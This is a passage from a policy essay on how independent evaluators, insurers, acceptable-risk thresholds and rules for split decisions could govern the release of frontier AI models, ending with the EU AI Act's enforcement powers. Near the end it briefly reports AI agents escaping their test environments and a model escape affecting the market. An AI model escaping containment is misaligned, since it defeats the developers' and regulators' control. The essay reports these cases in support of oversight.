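- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
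- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones.

Towards the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at factories with ordinary audits, which allowed a direct comparison:

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' readings of particles in smoke that were just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
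| Repeat readings of particles in smoke that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

("Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that audited both groups of factories at the same time reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on more honest firms joining the scheme. But the reforms didn't end false reporting. Auditors still reported a far larger share of smoke readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

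About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with reformed audits than at those with ordinary audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. These factories risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few very high readings at factories with ordinary audits. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

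Duflo and colleagues made the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as their pay depended on accuracy, which suggests that the new pay had an effect of its own, but this evidence is weaker because all the reformed audits switched pay at the same time. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors would eventually collude with the people checking them.

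### When nobody has the true reading

AI developers usually choose their evaluators and often pay them, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to expect that professional rules alone won't keep such evaluators honest, and that the same people can do better under different incentives. The improvement probably won't be the same size in AI, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar factories, while AI has few leading developers and few people who can assess them. The factories also cut pollution mainly where an honest report could lead to a severe penalty, so better reports about AI may change little if developers face no consequences for bad results.

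The repeat readings are the hardest part to copy. A second team can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney, but no such measurement exists for the probability of a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on the best methods for modelling AI risk and lists ways of validating the models among the open questions. A fund could pay evaluators for agreeing with a second evaluator, but that would reward them for guessing what the other would say, and both could be wrong in the same way.

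Some of an evaluator's work has a right answer. A second team can repeat a hacking test or check whether a log contains what the first team reported. A central body could also create cases where it already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work. For AI, the central body could train a model to have a hidden dangerous ability and see which evaluators find it. Evaluators who missed it would deserve less trust when they called a real model safe. But planted flaws can't test how well an evaluator judges the chance that a flaw will lead to mass deaths, and bias may matter more in that judgment than in finding the flaw.

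### Who pays and who chooses

Kalkar and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, want a law that makes developers pay into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found, so evaluators would have no financial reason to understate or exaggerate danger. The plan is partly a response to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another.

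Anthropic also thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. A voluntary fund would be less secure. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but the board still relies on Meta for more money. Even a compulsory fund would leave evaluators dependent on developers for access. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let evaluators report insufficient evidence as a formal finding, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

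They propose that evaluators bid for the work rather than being assigned purely at random. Where several were qualified, the administrator would choose by rotation or competition. The developer could object to a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. This seems sensible when so few people have the right skills, since a random draw could easily send a software specialist to assess a biology risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also notes a drawback of rotation, since each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's books. A random draw among qualified teams, for a fixed term of two or three years, might keep most of the benefit of random assignment.

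Separating advising from auditing is easier. An evaluator that helped design a safeguard has a reason to conclude that it works, and one that sells advice may not want to upset a customer. Since 2002, US law has barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI. The drawback is that whoever finds a flaw may be the best person to help fix it. The evaluator could still explain the flaw in detail and leave the paid repairs to someone else.

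### Insurers with money at stake

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk and loses customers if it overestimates one, so it has a reason to be accurate. Its price also suggests an upper limit on its estimate. If it charges $5 million a year to cover a $1 billion loss, it presumably thinks the chance of having to pay the full amount that year is below 0.5%.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurers could make the most advanced AI safer, but probably won't without a law designed for the purpose. Critics of relying on insurers point to cases where insurers charged too little to win customers, or even encouraged clients to hide information. Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout proposes requiring insurance against catastrophes, ideally from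 a specialist insurer that the developers own jointly, and forbidding a developer from using an insurer that it owns alone. Under joint ownership, each developer would have to help pay for the others' disasters, which would give it a reason to want their risks assessed honestly.

An insurer has a financial incentive to estimate losses accurately only up to the most it would have to pay. If its limit is $1 billion, it loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion, and nobody would be left to make a claim after human extinction. A developer could therefore learn something from an insurer's estimate of the risk of a disaster that the insurer could afford to cover, but much less from its estimate for the worst disasters.

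## Acceptable risk and who may decide it

Suppose a developer and an institute get past bias, missing records and unreliable tests, and agree that a launch has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. They can still disagree about whether to launch. If release brings a benefit of 5 units when nothing goes wrong and a catastrophe costs 1,000, release pays on average only if

(1 − *p*) × 5 > *p* × 1,000

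The probability *p* then has to be below about 0.5% to justify a launch, so the developer should withhold the model. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the limit rises to 4.8%, as in the earlier examples, and the developer should launch.

The harms at stake also determine whether a disagreement about probability matters. Suppose the developer estimates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the institute estimates 1%. If the harm from a catastrophe is 1,000, the two estimates lead to opposite choices, and the developer has to decide which to rely on. If the harm is 100, both estimates permit release, and the developer can leave the dispute unresolved. More tests of the model won't show whether 100 or 1,000 is the right figure, because that depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with going without the product.

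### How much risk is too much

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. He thinks a developer with a very advanced model has an even stronger duty to hold back, because it doesn't know the probability of disaster, far more people could die and it has asked hardly any of them. But he doesn't demand zero risk, which nobody could achieve, and he wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash.

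Multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of deaths doesn't easily settle how much risk is acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 8,000 deaths on average, which sounds like far too many for one product. Including a conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people raises the average to 10 billion. With some larger estimates of the future population, even a chance of 1 in 10³⁰ comes to trillions of deaths, and by that standard even ordinary actions like crossing a street could hardly be justified. Häggström takes the 8,000 seriously but doesn't treat such calculations as decisive.

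The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that someone would accept for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. He reasons that other things threaten humanity too, and that AI might help with them. If AI cut the other risks of extinction from 5% to 1%, for example, adding 2% from AI would still lower the total. But Aaronson's figure is for AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each release. At 2% per release, with independent risks, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total at 2%, each of the 35 could add only about 0.06%. The risks probably aren't independent, since a new version that closely resembles a safe one adds little danger. Even so, a company that applies the same limit to each new model could take on much more total risk than it meant to accept.

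*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the limits that regulators use in other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. For a UK nuclear plant, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Aaronson's 2% is 200 times the 1 in 10,000 limit, though he is weighing it against benefits that a power station could not offer.

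Koessler and colleagues want AI developers to set similar limits, but not to let the limits alone settle decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. Writing down a limit in advance makes it harder for a company's staff to persuade themselves later that a risk is acceptable, but it also gives them a reason to produce a low estimate. For now, Koessler and colleagues would have companies use the limits to set capability thresholds and base launch decisions mainly on those thresholds, though the thresholds would still depend on unreliable risk estimates. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, which makes sense when the public bears most of the risk.

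### When nobody can honestly give a number

Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, doubts that numerical risk estimates can tell people what they may do. Her example is someone who wants to know how risky it is to walk their pit bull. The owner uses national statistics to estimate about 1.4 accidents per million hours of dog walking. The breed and the crowded neighbourhood probably raise the risk, while the leash and the owner's experience lower it, but the owner has no data on how much. Burri thinks a careful reasoner would refuse to give a figure for this dog. A moral rule that depends on the figure would then give the owner no guidance, and it would leave unsettled whether many everyday activities are permissible.

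She suggests that people should generally follow society's rules, such as leash laws, if data for the whole society show that the rules keep the total risk low enough and that less restrictive rules wouldn't work as well. But a retired police dog handler may be justified in skipping a compulsory beginners' training course, and a novice shouldn't take on an aggressive dog strong enough to overpower him, even if he could obey the leash law.

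A developer is like the dog owner but has much less data, so Burri's argument counts against using "below 0.5%" as the test of whether a launch is permissible. Her argument doesn't yet provide a replacement, because she offers her solution for activities that society already regulates well. A developer that refuses to give a number must still choose whether to launch or wait. Burri accepts that you can sometimes show that a risk is below a limit without measuring it. For example, if a dog owner is safer than average in every respect, the average is an upper limit on that owner's risk. A developer could similarly argue that a model adds little danger if it is weaker than one already on the market and has stronger safeguards, but this argument won't work for the most capable model in the world.

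Her exceptions are also easy to abuse. Burri has noticed that many dog owners are sure their own dog would never attack anyone. A developer that exempts itself from a safety rule because it considers itself unusually careful may be making the same mistake.

### Whose caution counts

People who agree on how likely and how bad each outcome is can still differ in how willing they are to take risks. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, examines the philosopher Lara Buchak's view that when you choose for someone else, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would leave mild or moderate pain in either case. If you don't know their attitude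 to risk, Buchak thinks you should normally use ice.

In her theory, you start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvements, each with a weight that depends on its probability through a function *r*. The value of a launch, if a catastrophe costs 1,000 and success brings 5, is

−1,000 + *r*(1 − *p*) × 1,005

and the developer should launch if this is above zero. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected utility, and the limit is 0.5%. A more cautious person might use *r*(*x*) = *x*², which counts an even chance of an improvement as only a quarter, and the limit falls to 0.25%. Buchak suggests that someone close to the edge of reasonable caution would count an even chance as a sixth. If *r* is a power of *x*, that brings the limit down to about 0.19%. So a launch with a 0.3% risk passes the ordinary test but fails Buchak's. Her most cautious attitude still changes the limit by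 a factor of less than three, while estimates of the risk can differ by a factor of ten or more.

Mogensen's objections apply to choices that affect a group. Suppose two people each have 5 units of welfare, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. The toss is certain to raise the total from 10 to 11, so someone who cares only about the total should toss the coin. But if both people use *r*(*x*) = *x*², each values the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would prefer to keep 5. Mogensen argues that respecting their attitudes to risk means not tossing the coin, which conflicts with judging choices only by how good their outcomes are. He also knows of no acceptable way to extend this kind of respect to choices that affect who will exist, as choices about the distant future do.

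His second objection doesn't apply to people alive now, who exist whatever the developer decides. His first is also weaker for them, because a catastrophe would be the worst outcome for nearly everyone. If they were all equally cautious, adding up their separate judgements would give the same answer as judging the total, but they aren't. Someone with a terminal illness might accept a risk that a healthy parent would refuse, because it brings a chance of a cure.

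A cautious person wouldn't always favour preventing extinction, either. Mogensen discusses Richard Pettigrew's argument that humanity's survival is a gamble, because the future could be terrible. Someone cautious enough who wanted only to maximise total welfare might then have to prefer that humanity die out. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to distrust such reasoning, and Mogensen thinks respect for other people's attitudes can't support it.

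### Consent from the people at risk

A doctor needs a patient's informed consent before a risky operation. Häggström doesn't think this requirement transfers well to a technology that affects everyone. If everyone had to consent, one person out of eight billion could stop any large project. If a majority could overrule the rest, some people would face a risk they had rejected, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent.

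Häggström still thinks companies need democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and says no such election has happened. He mentions polls suggesting that most people in the West would like AI development to slow down, though answering a poll is not the same as making an informed collective decision. Even an ideal American election would exclude most of the people an AI catastrophe could kill.

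Correctly estimating a catastrophic risk at 1% doesn't give an outside institute the authority to consent to that risk on everyone else's behalf. A national body answers to an elected government, so a limit it sets has some authority within that country. A nonprofit evaluator lacks that authority even if its evidence is better.

### If a rival would release it anyway

A developer may argue that holding back achieves nothing because a competitor will release a similar model, but this need not raise the limit on acceptable risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a rival release, the two models would be equally dangerous, and releasing both is no riskier than releasing one. If the risk is 1%, withholding the model lowers the total risk by only 0.1 percentage points. The launch also adds an expected benefit of only 0.5 units rather than 5, because in the same 90% of cases the public would get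 the benefits from the rival. The added risk and the added benefit both shrink tenfold, so the model's full 1% risk should still be compared with the 0.5% limit, even though 0.1 points seems to fall well within it.

The argument therefore works only if the developer's model would provide a benefit that the rival's wouldn't. Revenue is one possibility, but it is a poor reason to put strangers at risk. Safety is a better reason if the developer's model would replace a more dangerous one, but if people use both, the total risk may rise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that making AI systems do what people intend would remove only one of several dangers. People could still misuse such systems, and competition could still lead societies to hand them more and more power.

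Häggström thinks "someone else will do it" helps to explain why companies race but doesn't excuse them. He compares this reasoning to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. He responds to the claim that China would go ahead anyway by saying that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. Five companies might each be willing to stop if the others did, but all continue because they expect the others to.

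### Does thin evidence call for caution?

Suppose a developer puts the risk at 0.3% after two weeks of testing. This is below the 0.5% limit, but many people would feel that the developer doesn't know enough to launch. People want more evidence when more depends on the answer. You might trust a friend who says from memory that a dish contains no nuts if you merely dislike nuts, but you would read the packet if they could kill you. Some philosophers hold that the stakes even affect whether you know that the dish is safe. On their view, the developer may not know that its model is safe even if it is right to put the probability of safety at 99.7%.

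A defender of expected utility would reply that the example needs no special rule about evidence, because death is so bad that even a small chance of it makes reading the packet worthwhile. The 1,000 assigned to a catastrophe already reflects how terrible it would be, so also requiring confidence would count the stakes twice. If the developer had to decide today, the amount of evidence behind the 0.3% would make no difference, as with the two teams that ran hacking tests.

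But developers can usually wait. Suppose the thin evidence leaves a 75% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 25% chance that it is 0.9%, which averages 0.3%. Launching now is worth about 5 − 3 = 2 units. If two more months of testing would reveal the true risk, the developer could launch only if it was 0.1%, which makes the option worth about 0.75 × 4 = 3 units. If the delay loses 0.5 units, waiting is worth 2.5, more than launching now. A developer that already knew the risk was 0.3% would gain nothing from the tests and should launch. Expected utility can therefore justify caution when evidence is thin, but only if the expected benefit of gathering more evidence exceeds the loss from delay.

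A very low estimate also deserves suspicion when the argument for it might be wrong. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million risk, but the calculation has a 1% chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Doubts about an argument can also lower an alarming estimate.

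Caution is harder to justify when the estimate is only a range, such as 0.1% to 5%. One rule is to plan for the highest probability in the range, which would rule out the launch. This protects people from an optimistic guess, but anyone could then widen the range and stop the launch by suggesting a new way for things to go wrong, however weak the idea. Häggström's demand that developers demonstrate safety has a similar effect, because it counts every unknown against the launch. He thinks current tests cannot demonstrate safety, so for now his standard would stop the most advanced work.

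Stopping can also do harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. It lists human extinction as the consequence of wrongly refusing to sign. A nation that wrongly halts could lose economic, scientific and medical benefits, and fall behind countries that ignore the treaty. Delaying one product by two months does far less harm than such a halt, so limited evidence is a much better reason for a delay than for a permanent ban.

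### Rules for a split decision

When the developer and the institute can't agree, they need a rule for deciding. With the limit at 0.5%, three simple rules give these results:

| Rule | Developer 0.1%, institute 1% | Developer 1%, institute 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the external estimate | Withhold | Launch |
| Average the two | Withhold (0.55%) | Withhold (0.55%) |
| Let the more cautious one bind | Withhold | Withhold |

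The rules differ only when the developer's estimate of the risk is higher than the institute's. Adopting the institute's estimate would then let the developer launch despite its own higher estimate, which would be reckless if that estimate were based on records the institute hadn't seen.

Averaging is easy to manipulate. If the institute reports 0.9% and the developer honestly reports 0.3%, the average is 0.6%, which is too high to launch. If the developer instead reports 0.05%, the average falls to about 0.48% and the launch can go ahead. Under the cautious rule, the developer would gain nothing by understating its estimate, though an institute that wanted to stop the launch could still exaggerate its own.

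Suppose both sides use the test from the earlier examples and make independent mistakes. With the same losses as before, following the institute alone gives an expected loss of 2.45 per model. Releasing a model only if both sides pass it cuts this to about 1.26. But if the loss from withholding a safe model is 20 instead of 5, the expected losses are almost equal, at 3.80 for following the institute and 3.82 for requiring both to pass it. Above 20, letting either side block a launch gives a higher expected loss than following the institute alone.

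Each of these rules leaves out evidence that pooling would use. But the two sides can follow them even when they won't share what they know, and can agree on one before either has seen the results.

### Five developers and one mistake

The choice of rule matters more when several companies can act. Suppose a new kind of model is too dangerous to release, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

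1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With ten developers, it is 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic party decides for everyone, even if all the parties want what is best for the world and are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Commercial pressure would make the problem worse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and became the country's most hated pest.

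Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic party then decides. If every judge also has a 10% chance of wrongly calling a safe model dangerous, the possible arrangements compare as follows:

| Who decides | Chance that someone releases a dangerous model | Chance that nobody releases a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| One shared external estimate | 10% | 10% |
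| A majority of the five developers | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any developer can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Using a shared estimate makes it much less likely that any developer releases a dangerous model, but if the estimate is wrong, all five make the same mistake. The average number of wrongful releases is 0.5 whether the developers rely on the shared estimate or decide separately. The shared estimate therefore helps a great deal if one release is enough to cause the catastrophe, but not at all if the harm is proportional to the number of releases.

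A majority vote does far better than a shared estimate here if the five make independent mistakes. But they use similar tests and read the same research, so the real improvement would be smaller. The voters may also share a bias. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out, which leaves its supporters to vote. This seems likely in AI, because people who consider the technology too dangerous have good reason not to start a company that builds it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss giving a vote to everyone the project would affect, but don't settle the question.

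A developer could also correct for the curse by itself. If half of such models are dangerous, each developer is right 90% of the time, and one developer judges the model safe while the four others judge it dangerous, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is dangerous. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that rational people would allow for this before acting, so the full curse affects only those who naively follow their own judgement. But if everyone always held back, nobody could infer their views from their inaction. In one of the post's examples, with 15 people who are each right 75% of the time, those who favour acting should do so only about 15% of the time. They still make many mistakes, and voting reduces these much faster. A developer also has to know why its rivals haven't launched, since they may not have finished their models.

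Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who can't reach agreement "comply in action, defy in thought," that is, defer to the group in what they do but keep their own opinion.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, objects that people who acted without society's approval have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now see as progress came from those who defied their contemporaries, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that a bias towards acting alone benefited them.

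Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, adds that institutions often catch such mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials will test for dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for poorly regulated fields and for new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Because there is so little data about extreme events, people have to rely on their own theories, so their judgements are likely to vary more.

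### Duties to be tested and duties to obey

The law can bind a developer that disagrees with an outside estimate. It can require the developer to let outsiders test a model and, as a separate duty, to act on what they find. The European Union's AI Act includes both duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the office can do this if it lacks the information to tell whether a developer is following the Act, or if it wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

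The duty to obey comes from the European Commission's *Article 93*. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk, the Commission may request safeguards or, where necessary and appropriate, request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine developers that don't comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

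The Commission can stop a developer from selling a model in the EU but cannot make a worried developer launch one, so the more cautious estimate comes close to being binding. The EU AI Act doesn't set a probability at which the Commission must act, so officials still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. They may also have less evidence than the company. Shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

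So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It made its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Act requires developers of very capable models to use external experts for testing, and that she had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

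It is unclear how far these powers reach before a model launches. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so experts doubt it covers the July attack. However, a Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the official is right, the Commission may still be unable to intervene until a model has escaped, which would be too late for some of the worst risks.

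California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply while rejecting everything the evaluators concluded. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028, but developers will have to act on the auditors' conclusions only if the law also requires that. The White House accord with leading AI companies is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to accept testing or act on the findings.
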